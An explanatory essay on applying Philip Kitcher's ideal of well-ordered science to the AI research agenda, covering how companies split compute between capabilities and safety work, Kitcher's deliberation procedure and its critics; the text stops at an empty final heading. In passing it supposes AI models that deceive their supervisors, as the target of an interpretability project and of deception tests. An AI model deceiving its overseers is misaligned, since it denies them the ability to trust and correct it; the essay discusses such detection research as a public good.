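# Well-ordered science and public control over the AI research agenda

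## What is the AI research agenda, and who sets it now?

Well-ordered science is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal for directing research. He holds that a society's research priorities are right when they match what informed citizens would choose if they deliberated with regard for one another. Researchers then carry out the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case for this ideal because a few companies pay for much of the most advanced work, and experts disagree about how much good or harm it will do.

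A research agenda is the set of lines of research that a company, country or field pursues, together with the resources each line receives. A line of research is a connected series of projects on one problem. Its yield is whatever it would produce with a given amount of resources, including harmful results such as weapons.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. In a scaling experiment, for example, a company trains models at several sizes to learn which ideas work before it pays for a large training run. Other teams generate synthetic data, which is machine-produced material for training models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists both among the main uses of computing power in AI development.

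Safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) surveys the field, which includes interpretability and scalable oversight. Interpretability researchers study the computations a model performs between receiving a question and producing an answer, hoping to predict and steer its behavior. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways people could supervise a system more capable than they are. One proposal is debate, in which one system answers a question, a second system (often a copy of the first) argues against the answer, and a human supervisor who could not have judged the answer directly decides which system won. To test such a method, researchers pick a subject in which the model is more capable than the supervisor but less capable than an expert. The expert then checks how well the supervisor did.

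The two kinds of research overlap, since a method for controlling a model can also make it more useful, but they are distinct enough to compete for resources.

### Why an agenda is a choice

Money, skilled people and computing power (compute) used for one line of research are not available for another. The conflict is easiest to see with compute, because a chip running an interpretability experiment can't train the next model or serve a paying customer at the same time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs its compute as a single pool for all its work, and its customers want more than it has. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* takes both facts from the company's prospectus, and adds that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

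*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but people lose some service. If it comes from capabilities research, new capabilities arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time before each advance, but the world spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development ends.

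In Gan's baseline, using customers' compute for safety work early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent where the initial danger is lower. These percentages are not predictions, because Gan assumes both the starting probabilities and how fast safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk. That rate is close to what someone making the real decision would most want to know. The tradeoff exists whatever the true numbers are, since raising the safety share means someone gives something up, while not raising it leaves someone bearing a risk.

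### Who decides

Companies make most of the decisions about the largest systems, but their capital spending is a poor guide to their research. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of four companies for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of 30 October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. This money is for infrastructure, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that most of the latest quarter's spending went on chips and sites for servers. Companies can use the same chips to train a model, test a safety method or answer customers' questions, and a capital budget doesn't specify which.

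OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. The 2024 figure was about five-eighths of the company's total spending that year, based on the accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that most of AI companies' research and development spending does not go to producing the next product. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, the final training runs of released models took a little under 10 percent. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Three companies are a small sample and the margins of error are wide, but if the pattern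 is general, most of the research budget is open to choice, unlike the cost of a final training run.

Companies also decide how much of their compute goes to research, and they decide differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers for $2.38 billion. The two splits are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's larger share includes its staff's everyday use of Claude.

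Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, sets out who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. A trust, whose members are to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. On matters that go to stockholders generally, a body controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so outside shareholders could not outvote it. Members of the public can buy shares but have no other formal role, though the trustees may well try to act on their behalf.

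Investors and suppliers have influence too. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both also rent it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Competition also limits what each company feels free to do. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. These insiders have reasons to describe the race as irresistible, so their testimony is more reliable as a description of how the pressure feels to them than as a measure of its strength.

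Governments influence the agenda by funding research, through grants and their own institutes, and by passing laws that can limit what companies do. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, described its purpose as advancing the understanding and mitigation of risks from advanced AI. Philanthropic funders work mainly through grants, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that AI safety has become a funding area for grantmaking bodies. A grant can sustain research that no company would pay for. Public and charitable funding totals are hard to interpret, however, because a budget with "AI" in its title may cover university research, computer purchases or the use of existing software in a government office.

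Individual researchers also choose what to work on, and the best known can raise a great deal of money for it. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories, or neolabs, which together raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded one of the most prominent, Safe Superintelligence, which has reportedly raised $8 billion and lists a safe superintelligence as its only product. So investors will sometimes fund research without quick returns, at least when they trust the person who proposes it.

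Much of the AI research agenda does not result from anyone's deliberate choice. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt goals that lack good support. One of its examples is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), which brings researchers reputation and money even when the test poorly measures performance in real use. The paper also cites the argument that deep learning, the method behind today's models, revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be available.

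### How much goes to safety

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent, and may overlap with safety work. If safety's share was also 6 percent in the first half of the year, it would have come to roughly $350 million, but this is a rough calculation from Tom's Hardware's estimate, which counts internal use along with research. Anthropic released the 6 percent figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it adds that it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

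Other estimates count papers. Georgetown University researchers found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, as DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported. A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. The yearly share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

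The figures of 2, 6 and 8 percent don't establish a trend, because they were measured differently. The Georgetown team searched the scholarly literature at large, while the conference count covers only three selective venues, and the two teams sorted papers by different methods. A line of research that needs many people and few chips will also look large in a count of papers and small in a compute budget. Companies also choose what to publish, so one that releases its safety findings and keeps its training methods secret will seem more devoted to safety than it is. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts companies' publications, opens with a warning that the link between this measure and what it is meant to represent is dubious.

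Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety research includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, so work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation counts alongside work on catastrophes. Many people in the field talk as if only work on catastrophic risks from future systems counts. Estimates of how much safety research is being done could vary a good deal depending on the definition.

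Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data about AI. Anthropic's 6 percent is such a figure, so it calls for some caution. It is still useful, because companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute and the number is not obviously flattering.

### What a chooser needs to know

Even if the 6 percent figure is exact, judging whether it is too low requires a view of which outcomes matter and how much, and a forecast of what each line of research would produce with more or fewer resources. A simple way to combine them is to list a line's possible results, multiply the value of each by its probability at a given budget, and add up the products. The choice of where to spend more depends on how much the next million dollars would change each line's total, since a very valuable line can already have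 all the money it can use.

People can disagree about what research will achieve or about whose interests matter most. Suppose two trustees of a fund care equally about preventing a disaster, but they vote differently because one expects interpretability researchers to learn how to detect a deceptive model within five years and the other expects them to get stuck. Evidence could in principle bring them to agree. Two other trustees might share every forecast and still have a disagreement that no experiment on a model will settle, because one gives most weight to patients whom more capable systems could help soon and the other to people whom an accident could kill.

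Technical targets and value judgments are easy to confuse in practice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's long-term goal of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition contains a judgment that economic value is the thing to aim for, even though it reads like a technical target. The same paper also describes a failed forecast, in which the field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be misguided.

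Citizens can say which outcomes they care about, but most cannot judge what another year of work on interpretability or on larger models would produce, and the researchers who might advise them disagree. Can the public still make a sound choice between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe?

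## How does well-ordered science choose between lines of research?

In Kitcher's method for choosing between lines of research, imagined citizens, better informed than real ones, decide which outcomes they want from research and how much they want each. Experts then estimate how likely each line is to produce those outcomes. Kitcher presented the method in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011).

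### Significant truths

Nearly all truths interest no one. A record of the position of every object in an office for each minute of a year would be accurate but useless. So Kitcher argues in *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book, that research aims at significant truth, and that what is significant depends on context.

Kitcher thinks scientists have to be selective, and that they can't be without some idea of what people want to know or do. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, explains this through Kitcher's comparison with maps. No map could serve every purpose, because only the territory itself contains enough detail. A topographic map is good for changes in height but poor for finding an address, an electoral map leaves out roads and rivers, and a subway map distorts distances, which makes it easier for passengers to use.

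Kitcher questions the idea that science has a goal of its own, such as finding the laws of nature or the fundamental causes of things, that makes some truths significant for everybody. He asks what would be so valuable about reaching that goal, and he doubts that one type of explanation is best for all questions. For example, a chemical history of every conception would not help anyone who wondered why more boys than girls are born in large populations, but an account based on natural selection would.

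On this view, research can be significant because it has practical uses, such as cures, weapons or cheaper goods, or because it satisfies curiosity, such as a child's curiosity about a Tyrannosaurus in a museum. Brown thinks curiosity is a weak justification for so much of science, because he doubts that people will agree on what is interesting without further reasons. His objection probably matters less for AI than for cosmology, because people defend both capabilities research and safety research mainly for their practical results.

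Much research matters only because of its connection to other research. Kitcher represents these connections in a significance graph, a diagram in which arrows run from one question, claim or technique to others that inherit significance from it. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, gives an example from the history of syphilis. At the top is the question of how people can stay healthy, which makes it important to know what causes syphilis and how doctors can treat it. Before anyone discovered the bacillus, researchers also studied how cases vary with climate and season, because the pattern might contain a clue to the cause or the treatment. Once they had the bacillus, the arrows to the climate question disappeared, because its answer, though still true, no longer helped with anything that people cared about.

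A graph of this kind can't settle how to spend money. As Magnus points out, it shows that a project matters but not how much. People may also disagree about which questions belong at the top.

### Scientists, paymasters and majorities

Kitcher rejects three ways of choosing between lines of research. Two of these are internal elitism, in which scientists decide among themselves, and external elitism, in which they decide together with the people who fund them, the "paymasters". He thinks many rich democracies practise external elitism while their scientists struggle to replace it with internal elitism. Decisions about the largest AI systems also look like external elitism, with companies and investors as the paymasters. A famous researcher who can raise billions for his own laboratory comes closer to internal elitism.

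Kitcher argues that paymasters respond, at best, to the preferences people have before learning anything about the options. This is his reply to the usual defence, that paymasters have to give people what they want or lose customers and votes. Small groups fare worse, because neither a politician nor a company gains much by helping a minority that is thinly spread across the country and needs technology that is expensive to start developing. Paymasters may also find it more profitable to change what people want than to provide it.

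Early neglect can also become permanent. Kitcher's example is the contraceptive pill. Suppose that before it was developed, men preferred a pill for women, women preferred a pill for men, and researchers followed the men's preference. Even if both projects later receive equal funding, the female pill's head start means that a male pill will probably cost more or have worse side effects for some time. Women may then sensibly choose the female pill, although they would have preferred a male pill that was as cheap and safe. Anyone who looked only at their choices would conclude that research had served them well. Kitcher calls this a "Nonrepresentational Ratchet", and he says that only detailed sociological work could establish whether it happened with the pill. Something similar could happen in AI if years of investment in one type of model made further improvements to it cheaper than the first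 steps towards a safer design.

Scientists who seek public money have their own reasons to mislead. Supporters of the Human Genome Project told the US Congress about coming medical breakthroughs. According to Kitcher, most of the scientists had a deeper motive: to understand physiology and development over the long run. The immediate practical result, he says, was going to be genetic tests, often with little useful advice. He thinks well-informed citizens might have supported the project anyway. But because the public expected cures, researchers came under pressure to produce quick solutions, and few people prepared for problems such as genetic discrimination.

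The physicist David Goodstein defends the scientists in his review of the book for American Scientist (2002), where he calls himself an "unreconstructed internal elitist". He borrows Richard Feynman's idea that a problem is important if its solution also sheds unexpected light on other problems. Goodstein says that some scientists have a talent for finding such problems, and that the present system tends to identify and fund those scientists. If he is right, this is a good reason to let scientists judge which questions are fruitful, but not to let them decide who benefits from the answers.

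Leaving the choice to a majority vote would work no better. In what Kitcher calls vulgar democracy, researchers pursue a project if and only if most citizens would vote for it, given their existing preferences. He expects the result to be a "tyranny of the ignorant", in which most of the money goes to short-term benefits and a few fashionable topics, and little goes to questions of great scientific interest.

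In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson objects that Kitcher likes to reject two extremes and then present his own view as the moderate one. Many arrangements lie between vulgar democracy and elitism, so the defects of the extremes don't establish that Kitcher's is the best, and the case for it has to rest on the details of his proposal.

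### The ideal deliberation, step by step

Kitcher introduces the ideal deliberation with the example of a family that wants to spend a free evening together. Everyone says what they would like to do, how much they would like it, and why. They learn more about the options and about each other, rule out anything that any of them would find too unpleasant, and settle on a plan. If they had voted at the start, they might have chosen a different plan.

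People who deliberate about research begin with less knowledge than the family, because few of them know what researchers could do. Tutoring is meant to fix this by using significance graphs to teach them why each possible line of research might matter, both practically and to someone who is simply curious. Each deliberator considers how the research bears on their existing goals, then lists the outcomes they want it to promote and rates how strongly they want each one. These are their tutored preferences. For AI, the lists would also need to include outcomes that people want to avoid.

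The deliberators then explain their tutored preferences to one another. Kitcher assumes that they respect each other's wishes, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and don't expect anyone else to give up what they want for the majority's sake. Each aims for a list in which no one is substantially underrepresented, so their preferences change again as they hear about other people's needs.

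Next they need one weighted list for the whole group. If they all arrive at the same list, they have finished. If not, each says which lists they could accept as fair. Suppose one person would accept lists A and B, and another would accept B and C. B is the only list that both accept, so it becomes the collective list. If several lists are acceptable to everyone, they vote among those. If no list is acceptable to everyone, they vote among all the lists that anyone considers fair. Kitcher concedes that procedures like this can give strange results, a problem familiar from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about collective choice. He hopes such cases are rare enough not to matter here.

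Once the deliberators have a weighted list of outcomes, Kitcher turns to experts for the probability that each project will deliver them. Before this step, the deliberators needed to know only what research might achieve, which the tutors described. To find the right experts, they defer to scientists in general, who defer to the specialists in a field, who defer to the specialists in a subfield. Anyone with a personal stake in the project has to withdraw.

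This last condition would exclude many of the people who know the most about advanced AI, because they work for the companies that build it or own shares in them. Kitcher acknowledges that in the real world all the most competent judges may have an interest in the outcome, but he says the ideal deliberation can use ideal experts, who know everything the actual experts know and have nothing to gain. This is reasonable when defining an ideal, but it is little help to a government that needs to consult actual experts.

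For each possible budget, a disinterested arbitrator considers the ways of dividing the money among projects. For each division, the arbitrator multiplies the deliberators' weights by the experts' probability estimates and adds up the results. The arbitrator picks the division with the highest total, or reports several if there is no basis for choosing between them. The deliberators then choose a budget and the agenda that goes with it, by majority vote if they can't agree.

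The deliberators separately settle the moral limits on how researchers may work by discussing whose rights the research might violate. They may disagree, for example about experiments on animals. Kitcher suggests that if a minority objects to the only method of reaching some outcome, the others might give that outcome less weight, or pay extra for a method that everyone can accept.

Once there are results, the deliberators decide how to use them. The research may have changed their view of what matters, so they revise the list rather than simply carry out their original plan. The experts then update their probabilities, the arbitrator draws up new options, and the deliberators choose again.

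### When the experts disagree

Kitcher expects that there will often be no single agreed probability for each outcome. People may disagree about who the experts are, and the experts may offer only a range, possibly a wide one, or split into camps with different ranges. His solution is to give the arbitrator a report that lists every group of supposed experts, the probabilities each group gives, and how many deliberators would trust that group if they knew its full track record.

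Kitcher then tells the arbitrator to choose the division of money that best fits the views of the majority of the people deliberators most often regard as experts. He doesn't offer a formula for this, but says the arbitrator should proceed as we think disinterested, intelligent and reasonable people do when experts disagree.

This seems adequate when forecasts differ only a little and the worst mistake is a wasted grant. It is less convincing when a minority of experts expects a catastrophe. If the arbitrator adopts the majority's probabilities, the minority's warning has no effect on the agenda. Averaging all the forecasts would give the warning some weight even if most experts thought it far-fetched, and a reasonable arbitrator might well do that. Kitcher's text allows this, but the deliberators' choice then depends heavily on a method he hasn't specified.

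### Matching the outcome

The ideal deliberation is hypothetical. For science to be perfectly well-ordered, Kitcher requires institutions that always produce the results the deliberators would have chosen. This means that the agenda is the one they would pick, researchers work as efficiently as they can within the deliberators' moral limits, and people apply the results as the deliberators would recommend. Kitcher thinks that actually holding such a discussion among the whole population would probably be an "extraordinarily bad idea", since real people deliberate imperfectly and at great cost. He thinks perfectly well-ordered science is too much to hope for and wants a workable approximation.

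Because only the results count, the ideal doesn't by itself favour any form of government. Magnus remarks that a benevolent central office might be the best way to achieve it. In his review of Kitcher's later book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, Brown complains that Kitcher seems happy to let an elite run science as long as its decisions come close to the ideal. Brown contrasts him with the philosopher John Dewey, who would have preferred real public participation even if it led to different results.

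Kitcher proposes what he calls enlightened democracy, a shortened version of the ideal deliberation that real people could attempt. Scientists would tutor a decision-making group, which would also hear every widely held perspective in society. Sceptics reply that the tutoring will either take impossibly long or fail to change anybody's mind, in which case the group will decide much as an untutored majority would. Kitcher admits that he lacks the sociological evidence to answer them, and says only that nobody should dismiss the idea before trying it.

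Under the outcome test, an AI company's board could run a well-ordered research programme without consulting anyone, as long as its spending matched what informed citizens would have chosen. A company that held public consultations every month could still fail if its spending did not match. To apply the test, someone has to know what those citizens would have chosen, which requires the forecasts.

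### What the 2011 book changed

In *Science in a Democratic Society*, Kitcher calls the deliberation an ideal conversation and includes far more people in it. Under his new definition, science is well-ordered when its choice of problems would win support in a conversation "embodying all human points of view, under conditions of mutual engagement" (quoted in Jung, Kaiser and Seide, 2013, *Well-Ordered Philosophy?*).

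In Kitcher's 2001 version of well-ordered science, the deliberators represented only the citizens of the society that pays for the research, in proportion to how many people share each perspective. They had to learn about the needs of foreigners and think about future generations, but neither group had a vote. Kitcher doubted that people without shared democratic ideals could deliberate together, and he admitted that his defence of this arrangement was incomplete. In the later book, according to Brown, the conversation includes all humans, present and future, and perhaps other sentient animals. Its purpose is to give everyone a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life.

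The difference is large for AI. An accident with a powerful system could kill people in countries that had no part in building it, and a medical discovery could save them. If only Americans deliberated about American research, those people's interests would count only as far as the Americans chose to consider them. In the 2011 version, people from other countries take part as equals, and so do people who will be born after the decision. This makes it harder to say what the conversation would conclude.

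Kitcher also made significance a result of the deliberation rather than an input to it. Brown explains that in the earlier book scientists could work out which questions were significant before the deliberation, where moral and political values came in. In the later book, participants decide what is significant during the deliberation, with all those values included. Kitcher now applies significance to problems that people need to solve, where before he applied it mainly to truths. He keeps the significance graphs only as a useful way to explain research and guard against a short-sighted view of it. So researchers can no longer show that a problem is significant just by pointing to its importance within their own field. A higher benchmark score, for instance, matters only if informed people who took everyone's interests into account would want what the benchmark measures.

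The citizens in the conversation first learn about current research and future options and form their preferences, then adjust those preferences to one another's, and finally assess each option's consequences for their own society and for others. Experts enter at this third stage as witnesses, whom the citizens find through chains of deference as before. According to a passage that Jung and colleagues quote, if rival experts make incompatible forecasts, the citizens receive all the forecasts, with the grounds for each and the forecasters' track records. In 2001 the arbitrator was supposed to turn such a report into an agenda. Now the citizens have to weigh the forecasts themselves, and the passage gives no rule for doing so.

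The 2001 procedure dealt with choosing projects, setting moral limits and using the results. In the later book, Kitcher adds certification, the process by which a community of researchers accepts a claim as public knowledge. Brown says that the claim has to be true enough and significant enough, and that "true enough" depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a company's tests indicate that a new model does not deceive its users, with a one in twenty chance that the tests are wrong. That might be good enough for a model that recommends films, but nowhere near good enough for one that runs a power station. In well-ordered certification, researchers use standards of evidence that participants in the ideal conversation would endorse. Kitcher also wants the public to understand the methods well enough to trust the people who use them.

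Kitcher's book is more specific than its predecessor about whom research should help and how citizens might be involved. Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, mentions its call to prioritize the neglected diseases of the world's poor, a concern that also underlies the fair-share principle for medical research. Richardson also mentions its proposal for small groups of tutored citizens who would report back to their communities.

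### A deliberation about two AI projects

Suppose a country has $100 million of public money for AI research over ten years, and two teams apply for it, each needing the whole sum. The interpretability team wants a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving the people who supervise it. The antibiotics team wants to build a more capable model that can design new drugs against resistant bacteria. The deliberators follow Kitcher's 2001 procedure to choose between them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

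The deliberators start with ordinary preferences. A payroll clerk has seen an AI system get people's wages wrong and wants fewer mistakes. A pharmacist wants better drugs. A bus driver wants his shopping to cost less and has no opinion about either project.

The tutors draw a significance graph for the interpretability project. The top question is whether people can rely on a system whose work they can't check. An arrow leads from it to whether such a system is deceiving them, and another leads from there to a technical question about what happens inside a model when it states something false. The clerk had never seen the point of the technical question. She now realises that a deceptive system could hide exactly the errors she worries about, and her concern shifts from mistakes to undetected deception. The driver, who is waiting for a knee operation, learns that his surgeon will depend on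 antibiotics that still work, so he gives cheap shopping a lower priority.

Then they listen to each other. The pharmacist describes patients with infections that no drug she stocks will clear. The clerk asks who would notice if a hospital's AI system gave its staff false reassurances. Everyone ends up caring about both problems, though not equally. After some argument, they settle on a list they can all accept as fair, which gives 60 points to a reliable method of detecting deception and 40 to a new class of antibiotics. They also agree that neither team may use patients' records without consent, and both teams can work within that limit.

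To estimate each project's chance of success, the deliberators defer to scientists, who defer to specialists in machine learning and microbiology, who defer to the few people who have worked on these particular problems. Members of the two teams recuse themselves. The experts agree that the antibiotics project has a 45 percent chance of success. They split into two groups on the interpretability project, one putting its chance between 20 and 50 percent and the other between 2 and 5 percent. Knowing both groups' track records, 60 percent of the deliberators would trust the more optimistic group and 40 percent would trust the more pessimistic one.

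The arbitrator values the antibiotics project at 40 × 0.45, or 18 points. The interpretability project is worth 60 points multiplied by its chance of success, so it comes out ahead only if that chance is above 30 percent. If the pessimists are right, it is worth at most 3 points and the antibiotics team should get the money. Under Kitcher's rule, however, the arbitrator goes with the optimists, whom most of the deliberators trust. Their estimates put the interpretability project between 12 and 30 points, so either project could come out ahead.

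The arbitrator can return both agendas to the deliberators for a vote. But they have already agreed how much each outcome is worth, so they would be voting only on whether the interpretability team's chance of success is above or below 30 percent. They had called in the experts because they couldn't judge that themselves.

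## Why should an imagined public deliberation decide what researchers study?

If the imagined deliberators choose the interpretability project, a researcher who thinks they chose badly could ask why a decision by people who don't exist should have any authority. Kitcher gave one answer in his 2001 book and another in 2011, and critics have attacked both.

### Kitcher's case

Research helps some people but harms or does nothing for others. In health research, critics say that only about 10 percent of the money goes to diseases that cause 90 percent of the world's disease burden, which they call the 10/90 gap. Kitcher thinks this is wrong, and he wants a standard that explains why. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, agrees that philosophers need such a standard. Even someone who is happy with the present agenda has to say what makes it good.

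In 2001, Kitcher left it to an ideal deliberation to weigh people's competing interests, since members of a democratic society already accept that they should settle conflicts of interest as equals. He did not use the obvious standard of whatever makes people's lives go best overall, because he doubted that anyone could defend an objective account of a good life and had no method for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

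Kitcher's 2011 argument starts with the origins of ethics. As Brown explains, Kitcher thinks early human groups developed ethical rules through discussion among equals, as a "social technology" for dealing with failures of altruism. He denies that there are independent moral truths for anyone to be an expert on. In his view, a value judgment is correct if it would win support in the ideal conversation. A research priority is partly a value judgment, so the same test applies.

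*¿Tomando seriamente a Dewey?* (Mattarollo, 2022) describes Kitcher's distinction between oppressors whom people can identify, such as a tyrant, and oppression that is hard to trace because it has many causes or because no one in particular is responsible. Kitcher thinks democracy works well against identifiable oppressors, but hard-to-trace oppression persists in large industrial societies. AI research could easily add to it. If a translator loses her livelihood, or a town suffers an attack that an AI system helped to plan, it may be impossible to say which of many research decisions was to blame.

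The claim about expertise is the most persuasive part of the case. An engineer who has worked on interpretability for ten years knows far more than a nurse about what happens inside a model, but he has no special knowledge of how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to get new cancer drugs five years sooner. If his company makes that choice alone, its view prevails over the nurse's only because the company owns the chips. Kitcher would require a choice that both the patients waiting for drugs and the people exposed to the risk could accept as fair. The limits of expertise are a good reason not to let experts impose their values on everyone else, but a weaker reason to think that whatever an imagined public would agree on must be right.

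### What researchers know and planners don't

The classic argument for leaving scientists alone concerns knowledge. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagines a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the team can do no better than that person could alone. They will finish fastest if they work in sight of each other, so that whenever one helper adds a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi thought science advances the same way. Scientists read each other's published results, and each looks for a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for his abilities.

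No scientist understands more than a fraction of science, but each can judge work close to their own. Because the areas that scientists can judge overlap, chains of neighbouring specialists connect astronomy to medicine. In Polanyi's account, these chains keep standards similar across fields. He wants funders to follow the resulting "scientific opinion" and support the most promising people and subjects.

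In 1945 Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial. The list had almost no effect on the universities. He had argued that universities should simply appoint the best scientist they could attract, as Manchester had done when it hired Ernest Rutherford to work on radioactivity, then a rare specialism.

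Polanyi argues that steering research towards useful results is even harder, because nobody can foresee the uses. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he writes. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about possible technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded only a few months later.

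These arguments about foresight count against planning research in detail, but they don't answer Kitcher's question about values. The people doing Polanyi's jigsaw all want to complete the same picture, whereas people disagree about what research is for. Polanyi judges a contribution by its plausibility, accuracy, importance to the rest of science, interest and originality. Scientists may well be the best judges of these qualities, but someone with tuberculosis could still ask why those qualities should matter more than saving her life.

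In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Jamieson dismisses the usual defence of scientific autonomy as a self-serving "invisible hand" argument, like the business executive's claim that unregulated profit-seeking cures poverty. It is reasonable to be suspicious of people who argue for their own freedom from oversight, but their self-interest doesn't show that a planner would know more than they do.

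Kitcher and Polanyi can agree on a good deal. According to Longino's *Science and the Common Good* (2002), Kitcher puts the agenda and applications of research under public control, but not its methods. A citizens' panel would waste interpretability researchers' time by telling them which part of a model to examine next. Whether it could usefully choose between interpretability and another line of research depends on how well anyone can forecast what each would yield.

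Polanyi's argument also fits universities better than AI companies. He explicitly sets aside industrial and government laboratories, and his system works only if scientists publish. When a company keeps its training methods secret, outsiders can't see which problems its researchers have already solved. Those researchers may not be choosing their own problems either. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but calls for a more moderate version of his conclusions.

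Polanyi concedes that society could come to abhor a whole branch of science and stop it, as the Soviet Union did with genetics for 25 years. The Soviet ban is a poor model, but the concession matters for AI. If a line of capabilities research became dangerous enough, the public might care more about being able to stop it than about shaping it.

### Why an imagined vote?

Keren, a former student of Kitcher's, thinks that no plausible principle of equality could justify neglecting poor people's diseases, and that we don't need an imagined vote to explain why.

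Keren first responds to Kitcher's appeal to shared democratic values. Kitcher himself says that although we all value truth, the goal of science can't simply be truth. Keren replies that we can likewise all value democracy without wanting democratic procedures to settle every question. Whether they should settle what researchers study depends on why democracy is valuable.

One reason to value democracy is its effects. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improved people's characters, but people don't take part in a deliberation that is only imagined. Democracy may also lead to better choices. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter decides independently between two options and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group will almost always be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right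 about 98 percent of the time. We can easily imagine voters who meet these conditions, but that doesn't help unless we can predict how they would vote, and Keren thinks we are bad at this. He adds that if imagining a vote gave us all the benefits of holding one, we would have a powerful argument against real elections.

Kitcher (2002) partly answers this in *Reply to Helen Longino*, where he complains that readers often confuse his ideal with a procedure for reaching it. Doctors can aim at perfect health without being able to prescribe it, and a government could likewise aim at the agenda that ideal deliberators would choose. But Kitcher then needs a reason other than the good effects of voting to think that this agenda is the right one to aim at.

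Keren thinks equality is the best candidate but argues that it fails too. When the choice is between two questions in pure science with no foreseeable practical use, scientists who have devoted their lives to one of them have much more at stake than people who have never heard of either. If everyone's well-being matters equally, these scientists should arguably have more say in the choice.

His general argument covers two ideas of equality. If equality means a fair distribution of money or well-being, an imagined vote may not produce it, because the result depends on what the voters happen to want. If it means equal political power, people with equal power might vote to adopt some principle of fair distribution, which would then govern research without any further vote. Keren makes a similar point against the 2011 argument. The participants in Kitcher's ideal conversation might endorse utilitarianism,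 the view that we should maximise total well-being, and might then decide on those grounds that scientists or funders should have a greater say over research than everyone else.

Kitcher could answer some of this. His deliberators might choose to leave pure science to the scientists, and the agenda scientists then set would be well-ordered. Keren applies the argument about who has more at stake only to knowledge with no practical use, and for most AI research that argument favours the public. A researcher who has to abandon a capabilities project loses some years of work, while a criminal who misuses the resulting model could kill someone.

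### Whose money, and whose risk?

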